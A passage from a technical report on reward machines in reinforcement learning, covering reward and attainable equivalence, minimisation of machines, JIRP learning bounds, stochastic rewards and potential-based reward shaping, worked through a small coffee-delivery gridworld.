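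Xu and colleagues describe a third rule, for tasks with sparse rewards. The machine gives 1 on each transition that ends in an accepting node and is not a self-loop, and the only cycles allowed through accepting nodes are self-loops. Unlike the similar completion rule, this one depends on the graph's self-loops, so two automata for the same language can give different rewards. If we replace u₂ with two accepting nodes f₁ and f₂, where b leads from u₁ to f₁ and every label leads from f₁ to f₂ and from f₂ back to itself, the language is unchanged and the condition on cycles still holds. But the step from f₁ to f₂ isn't a self-loop, so it earns a second reward. On a, b, n the new machine gives 0, 1, 1 where the original gives 0, 1, 0. Xu and colleagues use the rule to describe a class of reward machines, and for that purpose the dependence on the graph isn't a problem. Someone who uses it to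 translate a language into rewards should minimise the automaton first, since the minimal automaton is unique up to renaming.

| Rule | Same language implies same rewards | Same rewards imply same language |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | yes | yes, except for the empty sequence |
| Completion | yes | no |
| Entry to an accepting node, except by self-loop | only after minimising | no |

The first row has an exception because a reward machine gives no reward before the first label. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (2017) makes the same exception for Moore and Mealy machines, which can express the same behaviour if the output of the Moore machine's start node is ignored. The two "no" entries can be illustrated with the language "an a, later a b" and the language of sequences that end in the first b after an a. A sequence leaves the second language as soon as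 another label follows, but neither rule penalises losing acceptance, so both languages yield a single reward of 1, at the first b after an a.

The amounts belong to the rule as well, since the language and the timing leave open, for example, how heavily to penalise failure.

### Why the optimal policies agree

Reward equivalence is a strict condition. If A and B satisfy it, they have the same optimal policies in every labelled environment whose states the agent can observe.

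Fix an environment and a policy π that chooses actions from the current state and the label history. The policy does not mention nodes, so the same π can run beside either machine. The probability of each trajectory depends on π and on the environment's transition probabilities, and the reward machine affects neither. Each trajectory has one label sequence, on which A and B give the same reward at every step, so its return is the same under both machines. (The discounted sum converges because a finite machine has only finitely many different rewards and γ is below 1.) Averaging over trajectories gives

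J_A(π) = J_B(π) for every policy π,

where J is the expected return. If two functions agree on every policy, the same policies maximise both. A policy that is optimal in either product translates into one over states and label histories, so it falls under the same argument.

An agent that can't observe the state may have to use the machine's node as its memory. Two equivalent machines with different nodes then give the agent different memories, and the proof does not cover this case.

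In a fully observed environment, one can minimise a reward machine before learning without losing an optimal policy. In the five-place environment, minimising the five-node machine reduces the product from 25 pairs to 15.

The argument also proves that, under any policy, the two machines produce the same probability distribution over entire reward sequences, not just the same expected return. The ranking of policies would therefore still be the same under A and B with a different discount factor, or with an objective that penalises variation in the return.

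Two machines can share optimal policies without being reward-equivalent. The machine that gives 10 on delivery is not reward-equivalent to the one that gives 1, but it multiplies every policy's return by ten, so the best policies are the same. Corazza and colleagues remark in passing that exact equivalence "is necessary for RMs" (ordinary reward machines), but it is sufficient, not necessary, for sharing optimal policies.

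### Carrying learned values to a new machine

A learner can use equivalence between parts of two machines even when the whole machines differ. Xu and colleagues do this in their algorithm for joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), which learns the reward machine while learning to act. The algorithm keeps a hypothesis machine and learns a policy for it. When an episode yields rewards that the hypothesis did not predict, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample and infers a new hypothesis, a smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples.

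The policy comes from *action values*, where q(s, u, m) is the expected return from taking action m in state s at node u and acting optimally afterwards. The basic version of JIRP discards its estimates of these values each time it changes the hypothesis, but the improved version keeps some of them. Xu and colleagues call node u of one machine and node û of another equivalent if the two machines give the same rewards on every label sequence when started at u and û. They prove that equivalent nodes have the same optimal action values for every state and action.

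The proof is an induction on the number of steps left. Let q₀ = 0, and let

q_k(s, u, m) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, m) · [ρ(u, ℓ) + γ · max over m′ of q_{k−1}(s′, δ(u, ℓ), m′)],

where ℓ = L(s, m, s′). Equivalent nodes give the same reward on ℓ. They also move to equivalent nodes, since a continuation that separated the successors would, with ℓ in front, separate u from û. If the values for k − 1 steps agree at all pairs of equivalent nodes, the two right-hand sides agree term by term, so the values for k steps agree too. As k grows, q_k approaches the optimal action value. Xu and colleagues state the theorem for two machines that both encode the environment's true rewards, which a mistaken hypothesis does not. The induction never uses that assumption, however, so the result holds for any two machines in the same environment.

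As an example, let the office-only machine be the old hypothesis and the coffee-then-office machine the new one. The node v₀ gives 1 on the next b and nothing afterwards, and u₁, "coffee in hand", does exactly the same. The nodes v₁ and u₂ never give anything. The office-only machine is in effect the coffee-then-office machine started with coffee already in hand, so the learner can copy values for two of the three new nodes. Only u₀ has no equivalent. The values at D, with the door open, show why it needs its own:

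| Node | Go to S | Go to E |
|---|---|---|
| v₀, office-only | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| u₁, coffee-then-office | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| u₀, coffee-then-office | 0.81 | 0.656 |

At v₀ and u₁ the agent should walk on to E and the office, while at u₀ it should turn back for coffee. Copying the values of v₀ to u₀ because both are start nodes would have sent the agent the wrong way until further learning corrected those values.

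Equivalent nodes have equivalent successors, so the method is better at reusing the late stages of a task. A change near the start of the machine leaves the later nodes reusable, but a change near the end affects every node that can reach it. If every node of the new machine can reach every other, either all of them have an equivalent in the old machine or none does.

The learner copies its current estimates, which may still be far from the optimal values that the theorem describes. That can slow learning, but Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP with this transfer still converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. In their office gridworld, it converged within 150,000 training steps, while two other learners had reached 60% of the optimal average reward after 200,000. One of those two tracked only which labels had already occurred. The JIRP runs combined the transfer with two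 other improvements, so the comparison doesn't show how much the transfer contributed.

### Random rewards

Some rewards vary even when the agent does the same thing. Corazza and colleagues use a mining task in which the agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a market. The price is drawn uniformly from between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the ore. An ordinary reward machine can't represent this, since it gives one fixed reward for each node and label. An algorithm that infers one from data either finds no machine that fits, because the same label sequence has produced two different rewards, or builds a huge machine that memorises the noise. When Corazza and colleagues ran JIRP on this task, it kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time.

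Each transition in Corazza and colleagues' *stochastic reward machine* outputs a probability distribution over rewards, but the transitions between nodes remain deterministic. Exact equivalence would require two machines to output the same distribution at every step of every label sequence. They define a looser relation, *equivalence in expectation*, which requires only that the distributions have the same mean at each step. They prove that two such machines induce the same optimal policy in the same environment.

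The proof replaces every distribution in A with its mean, which gives an ordinary reward machine Â with the same graph. A policy's value in the product depends only on the expected value of each reward, so every policy has the same value under A and Â. The same step turns B into B̂. By assumption, Â and B̂ give identical rewards on every label sequence, so they are reward-equivalent and have the same optimal policies. A and B therefore also have the same optimal policies.

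Replacing each reward distribution with its mean and then minimising also gives the smallest machine under this relation, up to the choice of distributions. This merges nodes that differ only in the spread of their rewards.

By the lemma, a learning algorithm needs to recover only the mean reward of each transition. Corazza and colleagues propose an algorithm that assumes a known bound on the noise, equal to half the width of the widest reward range. It also assumes that two reward distributions have the same mean whenever an interval of twice that bound contains both their ranges. Suppose one transition's reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2. The first range contains the second, but the means are 0.5 and 0.15, so the assumption fails. If the second range is 0.1 to 0.9 instead, both means are 0.5 and the algorithm does not need to distinguish the transitions.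 The algorithm reached an optimal policy on the noisy mining task and did as well as JIRP when the noise was removed.

Whether that last pair of distributions is interchangeable depends on what the agent maximises. Suppose two machines on the five-place map, with the door open, reward only the first b. If no a came before it, both give exactly 0.5. If an a came before it, the *wide* machine draws the reward uniformly from 0 to 1 and the *narrow* machine from 0.1 to 0.9. The two machines are equivalent in expectation. An agent that maximises expected return goes past the coffee machine under both, because that route gives 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 and the corridor gives only 0.81 · 0.5 = 0.405.

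The agent now maximises the mean return minus the variance of the return. A uniform draw from a range of width w has variance w²/12, and discounting the draw by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81.

| Trajectory | Mean return | Variance, wide | Variance, narrow | Mean − variance, wide | Mean − variance, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, O | 0.45 | 0.0675 | 0.0432 | 0.3825 | 0.4068 |
| S, D, E, O | 0.405 | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

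This agent takes the corridor under the wide machine and goes past the coffee machine under the narrow machine. The lemma's proof fails at its first step, because replacing a distribution by its mean removes the variance the agent is trying to avoid. A risk-sensitive agent therefore needs a stricter relation, and equality of the full distributions at every step is enough.

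## Paying the same rewards on the traces an environment can produce

Reward equivalence compares machines on every label sequence, including those that no agent will ever produce. On the five-place map, the episode ends at the office, so no trajectory contains two b's. The coffee-then-office and repeat-delivery machines differ only from the second rewarded b. An agent on this map therefore collects the same rewards from both, although the machines aren't reward-equivalent.

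A label sequence is *attainable* in a labelled environment if some trajectory from the start state produces it with positive probability. Two reward machines A and B are *attainably reward-equivalent* in that environment if A(h) = B(h) for every attainable h. Shehab and colleagues call the corresponding set of infinite sequences the language of the labelled environment.

The attainable sequences on the map are easy to describe. S, D and E lie in a row, and every move between neighbours gives n, so the agent is at D after an odd number of n's and at S or E after an even number. An episode that reaches the office therefore has one of two label sequences:

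- an even number of n's, possibly none, followed by a, b;
- an even number of n's, at least two, followed by b, if the door is open.

The coffee-then-office machine needs three nodes if its rewards must be right on all sequences. With the door open, two nodes are enough on the attainable sequences, because the repeat-delivery machine has two nodes and gives the right rewards on them. One node is too few, because b must give 1 after a and 0 after n, n, and a one-node machine gives the same reward for every b. With the door closed, every b directly follows an a, so one node that gives 1 for each b and 0 for everything else is enough.

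The office-only machine also gives the right rewards when the door is closed, so in that environment it and the coffee-then-office machine have attainable reward equivalence. The coffee-only machine differs from both because it gives its reward on a.

Attainably equivalent machines have the same optimal policies in the environment for which they are equivalent. The proof for reward equivalence averages returns over trajectories that can occur, so the rewards only have to agree on those. The optimal policies may differ if the environment changes. If someone opens the door, the trace n, n, b becomes attainable, and the one-node machine gives 1 on it while the coffee-then-office machine gives 0. Under the one-node machine, an agent at D would walk on to the office without coffee, because that is worth 0.9 and going back for coffee is worth 0.81.

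Attainability depends on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. If the closed door gave way once in a million attempts, n, n, b would be attainable and the equivalence would fail, even though the expected returns would hardly differ.

### Testing two machines in one environment

The joint search for reward equivalence follows pairs of nodes. To restrict it to attainable sequences, we add the environment state and search triples (s, u, v), where u is a node of A and v a node of B. The search starts from the environment's start state and both start nodes. From (s, u, v), it checks each step that has positive probability, leading to a state s′ with label ℓ. If ρ_A(u, ℓ) and ρ_B(v, ℓ) differ, the machines are not equivalent, and the path to this point gives an attainable sequence on which their rewards differ. Otherwise the search adds the triple (s′, δ_A(u, ℓ), δ_B(v, ℓ)). With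 |S| environment states and |A| and |B| nodes in the two machines, there are at most |S||A||B| triples, so the search ends.

For the coffee-then-office and office-only machines, there are 5 · 3 · 2 = 30 possible triples. With the door closed, the search reaches only five: (S, u₀, v₀), (C, u₁, v₀), (D, u₀, v₀), (E, u₀, v₀) and (O, u₂, v₁). The two machines' rewards agree on every step between these triples. Opening the door adds a step from (E, u₀, v₀) on b, where the rewards are 0 and 1. The path ending in that step gives the sequence n, n, b.

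The triples also limit the length of a shortest trajectory on which the rewards of A and B differ. The rewards differ on the last step of such a trajectory. If the same triple occurred before two different steps, we could cut out everything between the two occurrences. The result would still be a possible trajectory, because the state is the same at both ends of the cut, and the machines would still reach the last step in the same nodes. They would therefore still give different rewards there, contradicting the assumption that the original trajectory was shortest. So no triple repeats, and the trajectory has at most |S||A||B| steps.

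Moore's rounds give a tighter bound, by an argument worked out for this report. At each state s, two nodes from either machine are in the same class after round h if they give the same rewards on every sequence of at most h labels that the environment can produce from s. Round 0 has |S| classes, one per state. As before, every round adds at least one class until the classes are final. There are at most |S|(|A| + |B|) classes, so at most |S|(|A| + |B| − 1) rounds change anything. If the start nodes of A and B differ on any attainable sequence, they differ on one of at most that length. For an environment with a single state that can produce every label, this is the bound m + n − 1 from the last section.

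### What JIRP can learn about the true machine

Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the rewards of one environment. These machines agree on the label sequences that trajectories produce, but they may differ on sequences the environment does not permit. JIRP, an algorithm that learns a reward machine and a policy together, receives rewards only on sequences the environment permits, so it has no evidence about the others.

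Xu and colleagues prove that, if episodes are long enough, JIRP's hypothesis almost surely becomes attainably reward-equivalent to the true machine.

1. The agent sometimes acts at random, so every attainable sequence that fits into an episode eventually occurs.
2. The true machine fits all the stored counterexamples, so the hypothesis, a smallest machine that fits them, never has more nodes. Only finitely many machines of that size use the rewards that occur in the task, and each counterexample rules out the current hypothesis for good. The hypothesis therefore stops changing at some point.
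3. If the final hypothesis still gave a wrong reward on some attainable sequence, it would also do so on one short enough to fit into an episode. That sequence would eventually occur and change the hypothesis again, which is a contradiction.

The third step determines how long the episodes must be. Xu and colleagues require a length of at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1,

where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of nodes in the true machine. The exponential comes from the way they represent the environment. The same label can lead to several states, so they build a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of all states the agent might be in, and there can be 2^|M| such sets. They combine this automaton with the task automaton of each reward machine, which has |A| + 1 nodes, and apply the usual bound for telling two automata apart.

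For 16 states and 4 nodes, the formula gives 655,359 steps, the argument from triples gives 16 · 4 · 4 = 256, and the refined bound gives 16 · 7 = 112. Deciding whether a given label sequence is attainable requires tracking sets of states, but the proof requires only one short trajectory on which the machines differ. Either smaller number can replace the exponential one in step 3 without changing the rest of the proof.

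*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* bounds its episode length with the same argument from triples and credits Neider and colleagues with an earlier polynomial bound. Its automaton controls the environment's transitions instead of the rewards. In one task, visiting gene sites in the right order permanently changes the course of a patient's symptoms, and the agent has to infer that order. The convergence theorem guarantees that the learned automaton induces the same dynamics as the true one, which is weaker than accepting the same language.

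The bounds differ greatly even for small tasks. The office gridworld in the JIRP experiments has 9 × 12 = 108 cells. If the state is only the agent's cell and the machine has four nodes, the exponential formula requires about 3 × 10³³ steps per episode, and the refined bound 756. Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps.

In their driving experiment, the learner arrives at a different machine from the true one. A car must travel from A to B through a residential area. At intersections, it must stop for exactly one time unit if it is on an ordinary road and must not stop if it is on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches B without breaking these rules. The nodes of the true machine record whether the car is on a priority road, travelling on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road, or has already broken a rule. The labels record whether the car stopped at an intersection,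 ended the step on a priority road, and reached B.

Some label sequences can't occur in this task. For example, a car that stops stays on the same road, so it can't stop on an ordinary road and end that step on a priority road. In one typical run, the last machine JIRP inferred had a different graph from the true machine, but Xu and colleagues report that the two are equivalent on all attainable sequences. JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this run, because the episodes had only 100 steps and the algorithm used a faster inference method that doesn't guarantee a smallest machine.

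In some cases no reward machine fits. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) considers an agent that has to estimate the labelling function. In its example, the true labels of a run are nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office, and the last step earns a reward of 1. Under a mistaken labelling, the fourth step is also labelled office but earns no reward, and no reward machine gives the right rewards under this labelling.

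*Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2021) studies a Mealy machine, the *tail*, that reads the outputs of another, the *head*. An environment is in effect a head that outputs labels, and a reward machine is a tail that turns them into rewards. A tail with the desired outputs exists exactly when no two runs of the head have the same labels but different desired outputs. One can check this in polynomial time, but for some families of heads and desired outputs, even the smallest suitable tail is exponentially large.

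### Why the smallest machine is no longer unique

For reward equivalence, two prefixes can share a node if they have the same rewards on every continuation. The condition is weaker when only attainable sequences count. Two attainable prefixes are *compatible* if they have the same rewards on every continuation that is possible after both. A continuation that is possible after only one prefix can't separate them, because the machine may do anything on it after the other. Circuit designers call such unconstrained entries *don't cares*.

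Compatibility is not an equivalence relation, because it can hold between x and y and between y and z without holding between x and z. The map with the door open gives an example.

| Prefix | Agent is at | Possible next labels and their rewards |
|---|---|---|
| a | C | b: 1 |
| n | D | n: 0 |
| n, n | S or E | a: 0, b: 0, n: 0 |

The prefixes a and n are compatible because they have no continuation in common. The prefix n is also compatible with n, n, because the only continuations they share are made up entirely of n's, which earn nothing. But a is incompatible with n, n, because b earns 1 after a and 0 after n, n. In a two-node machine, a and n, n must therefore lead to different nodes, and n can lead to either node.

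So there are several smallest machines. The repeat-delivery machine puts n with n, n. The *reset machine* does the same but returns to its start node after a delivery. The *alternating machine* puts n with a.

| Machine | Node | On a | On b | On n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | e₀ (start) | e₁, 0 | e₀, 0 | e₀, 0 |
| | e₁ | e₁, 0 | e₀, 1 | e₁, 0 |
| Alternating | x₀ (start) | x₁, 0 | x₀, 0 | x₁, 0 |
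| | x₁ | x₁, 0 | x₁, 1 | x₀, 0 |

The alternating machine switches nodes on every n, so its node x₁ means "carrying coffee, or at D". This causes no errors on the map, since no b can occur at D. All three machines give the right reward on every attainable sequence, and none of them can lose a node, but no two are renamings of each other. They differ on sequences that the map rules out:

| Machine | Rewards on a, b, b | Rewards on n, b |
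|---|---|---|
| Repeat-delivery | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Reset | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alternating | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

If the agent moved to a larger building where these sequences are possible, the three machines would specify three different tasks. The alternating machine would even reward the agent for reaching an office after one step without coffee.

### Finding a smallest machine

Circuit designers faced this problem long before reward machines existed. Paull and Unger (1959), in *Minimizing the Number of States in Incompletely Specified Sequential Switching Functions*, studied machines whose tables have unspecified entries. They found that no simple extension of the methods for complete tables works in general, and proposed a partly enumerative procedure. Perkowski (1997), in *The current approaches to state minimization*, attributes the difference between the two cases to compatibility between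 states, which is guaranteed to be an equivalence relation only if the table is complete.

Pfleeger (1973), in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, proved that deciding whether k nodes are enough is, in today's terms, NP-complete. This holds whether the designer only fills in the unspecified entries or may also split a node so that it can join more than one group. *Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962) describes more efficient procedures for certain tables whose unspecified entries all come from limits on how the inputs can change.

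In a reward machine's environment, whole sequences are impossible, and the same table entry may be relevant after one history and irrelevant after another. *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions* (Kim and Newborn, 1972) treats this case by having a second machine supply the first machine's input and ignoring the sequences that the second machine can't generate. According to Larrauri and Bloem, the procedure first makes the second machine's set of possible outputs deterministic, which can make it exponentially larger, and then solves a minimisation problem that takes exponential time in the enlarged size, so the total time is doubly exponential.

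Larrauri and Bloem avoid the first exponential by working directly with pairs of a head state and a tail node. For the coffee-then-office machine with the door open, their method starts from the six reachable pairs of the product. It marks two pairs as incompatible if some label is possible from both and earns different rewards. It then works backwards, also marking two pairs if the same label can take them to two pairs already marked as incompatible. Here it marks only (C, u₁) and (E, u₀), which earn 1 and 0 on b.

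The next step is to choose groups of mutually compatible pairs. Some group has to contain the start pair. The groups also have to be *closed*, which means that for each group and label, all pairs that the group can reach on that label lie together in some group. Each group becomes a node of the new machine. The three two-node machines correspond to three choices of groups:

| Machine | Group of the start node | Other group |
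|---|---|---|
| Repeat-delivery | (S, u₀), (D, u₀), (E, u₀), (O, u₀) | (C, u₁), (O, u₂) |
| Reset | (S, u₀), (D, u₀), (E, u₀), (O, u₀), (O, u₂) | (C, u₁) |
| Alternating | (S, u₀), (E, u₀), (O, u₀) | (C, u₁), (D, u₀), (O, u₂) |

With the door closed, no label separates (C, u₁) from (E, u₀). All reachable pairs then fit into one group, which gives the one-node machine.

Larrauri and Bloem find the groups with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They write a formula that can be made true exactly when n groups are enough, and they increase n until the solver succeeds. They start n at the size of a set of pairs that are all incompatible with each other, since each of these pairs needs its own group. On randomly generated machines, this method solved every instance in under a minute, while a direct translation into logic finished none of those with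 12 or more states within ten minutes. In about half of the instances, the starting value was enough to determine the answer without calling the solver.

They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. Their heads are deterministic, so the problem is hard even in environments without chance. The search over triples can check a proposed machine in polynomial time. Ordinary minimisation is still safe, since reward-equivalent machines are attainably reward-equivalent in every environment, but it may leave more nodes than necessary.

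In other applications, a specification allows several outputs for the same input. Suppose three nodes may output 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and 1 or 3. Any two of them share an output, but no output is common to all three, so checking pairs is not enough. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) adds conditions to the formula to handle such cases. *SemML 2.0* (2026), a tool that synthesises controllers from logical specifications, also extends the SAT-based method to cover them. Attainable reward equivalence doesn't need these conditions, because it fixes one reward for each step that can occur.

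JIRP solves a similar problem whenever it infers a hypothesis. The stored counterexamples fix the rewards on finitely many sequences, and the hypothesis may assign any rewards to the others. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether k nodes are enough is NP-complete here too. The faster method in their experiments arranges the stored sequences in a tree and merges its nodes one pair at a time, undoing any merge that contradicts a stored reward. It runs in polynomial time, but the result depends on which merges it tries first.

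### Minimising the product instead

An agent learns on the product, so the number of reachable pairs may matter more than the number of nodes. With the door open, the repeat-delivery and alternating machines both have six reachable pairs, as many as the three-node coffee-then-office machine. The reset machine has five, because it is in the same node at the office whether or not there was a delivery.

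Planning researchers worked on the size of the product before reward machines existed. In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision processes whose rewards depend on the history of states. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) explains that the traditional approach translates such a process into an ordinary one with *expanded states*, which include enough of the history to determine the rewards. Building the expanded process by hand can be very difficult, so researchers looked for ways to generate it from a logical formula that describes what to reward.

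*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* distinguishes two ways an expanded process can be as small as possible. It is *minimal* if all its expanded states are reachable and no two of them have the same environment state and the same rewards on all feasible continuations. It is *blind minimal* if the same holds with all continuations in place of the feasible ones. A blind minimal process may therefore keep two expanded states separate because their rewards differ on a continuation that the environment's dynamics rule out.

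On the map with the door open, the product with the coffee-then-office machine is blind minimal and has six reachable pairs. Two of these pairs, (O, u₀) and (O, u₂), are at the office. The continuation a, b would give different rewards from the two pairs, but the episode ends at the office, so no continuation is feasible. With rewards on steps, as in this report, the minimal process merges the two pairs and has five expanded states, one for each place, so it needs no memory beyond the environment state.

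The minimal process is much easier to compute than a smallest machine. Two expanded states with the same environment state have the same feasible continuations, so "same rewards on every feasible continuation" is an equivalence relation at each environment state. Partition refinement can therefore find the equivalence classes, which are the ones that gave the refined length bound. A smallest machine is harder to find because the same nodes have to give the right rewards at every environment state, including states with different possible futures.

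Thiébaux and colleagues nevertheless settled for the blind minimal process. Refinement needs the whole product, and even the minimal one can be larger than the original environment by a factor exponential in the length of the reward formula. Their solution methods avoid building all of it by searching forward from the start and creating expanded states only as needed, and they can stop early with a usable policy. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes the blind minimal process as the smallest that any such on-line translation can achieve.

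Their translation attaches to each environment state a formula for what remains to be rewarded and updates it after every step. Suppose the task gives a reward whenever a lamp is on exactly ten steps after a signal. The formula then has to record each signal for ten steps. If the lamp can never be on ten steps after a signal, this record is useless, but the translation could detect that only by exploring the environment ten steps ahead.

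Looking that far ahead also takes time. In the experiments of *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, solving the blind minimal process was often faster than computing the minimal one first. The implementation doesn't guarantee even blind minimality, because that would require recognising every pair of formulas with the same meaning, which is as hard as theorem proving in the logic. It applies quick simplifications instead and may keep a few duplicates.

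## Different rewards, same ranking of behaviour: scaling, shifting and moving reward

Reward equivalence and its attainable version both require two machines to give the same reward at every step. An agent that maximises expected return needs less agreement between the machines, because it compares only total rewards.

Fix a discount γ with 0 < γ < 1, and write G_A(w) for the return of machine A on an infinite label sequence w. Two machines A and B are *return-equivalent* if there are a number c > 0 and a number k such that

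G_B(w) = c · G_A(w) + k for every infinite label sequence w.

The machine that gives 10 on delivery instead of 1 has c = 10 relative to the coffee-then-office machine. Adding 1 to every reward gives k = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A machine can also move a reward to a different time. The *pay-later machine* gives the reward for each *a* one step late and increases it to make up for the discount.

| Node | On a | On b | On n |
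|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ (start) | g₁, 0 | g₀, 0 | g₀, 0 |
| g₁ | g₁, 10/9 | g₀, 10/9 | g₀, 10/9 |

The coffee-only machine gives a reward of 1 for an a at step t, which adds 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ to the return. The pay-later machine gives 10/9 for the same a at step t + 1, which adds 10/9 · 0.9ᵗ, the same amount. So the two machines give the same return on every infinite sequence, although they are not reward-equivalent and have different numbers of nodes.

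No two of the three original machines are return-equivalent. Multiplying returns by a factor and adding a constant can't make equal returns unequal. The sequences "n forever" and "a, then n forever" have equal returns under the coffee-then-office and office-only machines but unequal returns under the coffee-only machine, so the coffee-only machine isn't return-equivalent to either of the others. The sequences "n forever" and "b, then n forever" have equal returns under the coffee-then-office machine but unequal returns under the office-only machine, so those two aren't return-equivalent either.

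### Potentials on nodes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to move reward without changing the optimal policies. They give each state a number, its *potential*, and add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. In a reward machine, the potential Φ can sit on the nodes. The *shaped* machine keeps the graph and has the rewards

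ρ′(u, ℓ) = ρ(u, ℓ) + γΦ(δ(u, ℓ)) − Φ(u).

Toro Icarte et al. and Parac et al. use such potentials to help an agent learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a potential on nodes is a fixed function of the state once the state includes the node. The original theorem therefore covers these potentials. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches a similar result by letting the potential depend on the history of visited states.

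To see what shaping does to the return, let u(0), u(1), …, u(T) be the nodes that a run visits in its first T steps. The added terms sum to

Σ γᵗ · [γΦ(u(t+1)) − Φ(u(t))] = γᵀΦ(u(T)) − Φ(u(0)), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. A machine has finitely many nodes, so Φ is bounded and γᵀΦ(u(T)) goes to 0 as T grows. Shaping therefore changes every infinite return by the same amount, −Φ(start node), and the shaped machine is return-equivalent to the original with c = 1.

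In the coffee-then-office machine, let Φ be 0.5 at the coffee node u₁ and 0 at u₀ and u₂. Picking up coffee now gives a reward of 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. Each a or n read at u₁ gives 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and delivery gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. All other rewards stay at 0.

| Sequence | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, then anything | 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.9 |
| a, n, b, then anything | 0.81 | 0.45 − 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.81 · 0.5 = 0.81 |
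| a, then n forever | 0 | 0.45 − 0.05 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 |

The start node has potential 0, so the returns don't change at all. An agent that picks up coffee gets 0.45 in advance, and if it never delivers, the losses of 0.05 eventually use up the advance.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) presents the theorem's proof through the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ from both sides of the equation for the original rewards gives the equation for the shaped ones. The value of every action at a pair (s, u) therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(u), so the best action at each pair stays the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

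### Episodes that stop

The term γᵀΦ(u(T)) vanishes only if the run goes on forever. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an episode of N steps keeps the extra term γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the episode's last state. The agent's actions influence where and when an episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

Suppose a time limit ends every episode on the five-place map after one step. Going to C and going to D are both worth 0 under the coffee-then-office machine. Under the shaped machine, going to C gives 0.45, and the episode ends before the later losses occur.

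Adding a constant to every reward can do more damage. Adding 1 is the same as shaping with the potential −10 on every node, since 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1. This doesn't change the ranking of behaviour on infinite sequences, but on the map the episode ends at the office. An agent that fetches and delivers coffee now gets 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8, while one that walks between S and D forever gets 10, so the optimal agent never delivers.

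Grześ's example has two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, but the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second only 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses wrongly whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't help because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too. Counting the potential of the final state as 0 does work, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires this. The last step then subtracts the potential of the state the agent is leaving. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy because, if only the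 goal gives a reward, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return once the final potential is 0.

*Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) adds the shaping to the machine's own rewards and states the guarantee for machines whose goal nodes all have the same potential. If episodes stop at the goal, 0 is the safe choice for that potential. The potential of −10 on every node also gives all goal nodes the same value, but it reverses the best policy on the map.

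A reward machine can't apply Grześ's remedy by itself, because it reads only labels and a time limit has no label. One solution is to add a label, "end", that leads from every node to a sink with potential 0. Reading it at node u gives −Φ(u), which cancels the leftover term.

### Why a coffee bonus is not shaping

A designer might encourage the agent by giving 0.5 for every a, on top of the 1 for delivery. This bonus resembles the shaped machine without its corrections, and it can change the optimal policy. Suppose the map had a move from C back to S with the label n. Fetching coffee and delivering it would give 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Walking between S and C forever would give 0.5 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) ≈ 2.63, so the optimal agent would keep collecting coffee and never deliver it. Under the shaped machine, the same walk has a return of 0.

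In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, a case Klassen quotes. Progress towards the goal earned the agent a reward, but moving away from it cost nothing, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a robot footballer whose bonuses for reaching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

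*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives an exact test. A bounded reward term is a potential difference, for some bounded potential, if and only if the term on its own gives the same return on all infinite trajectories from the same start. The coffee bonus fails this test because it adds 2.63 to the return of the walk between S and C and nothing to that of "n forever". A bonus for only the first a also fails, because it adds 0.5 to the return of "a, then n forever" and nothing to that of "n forever".

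### A canonical form

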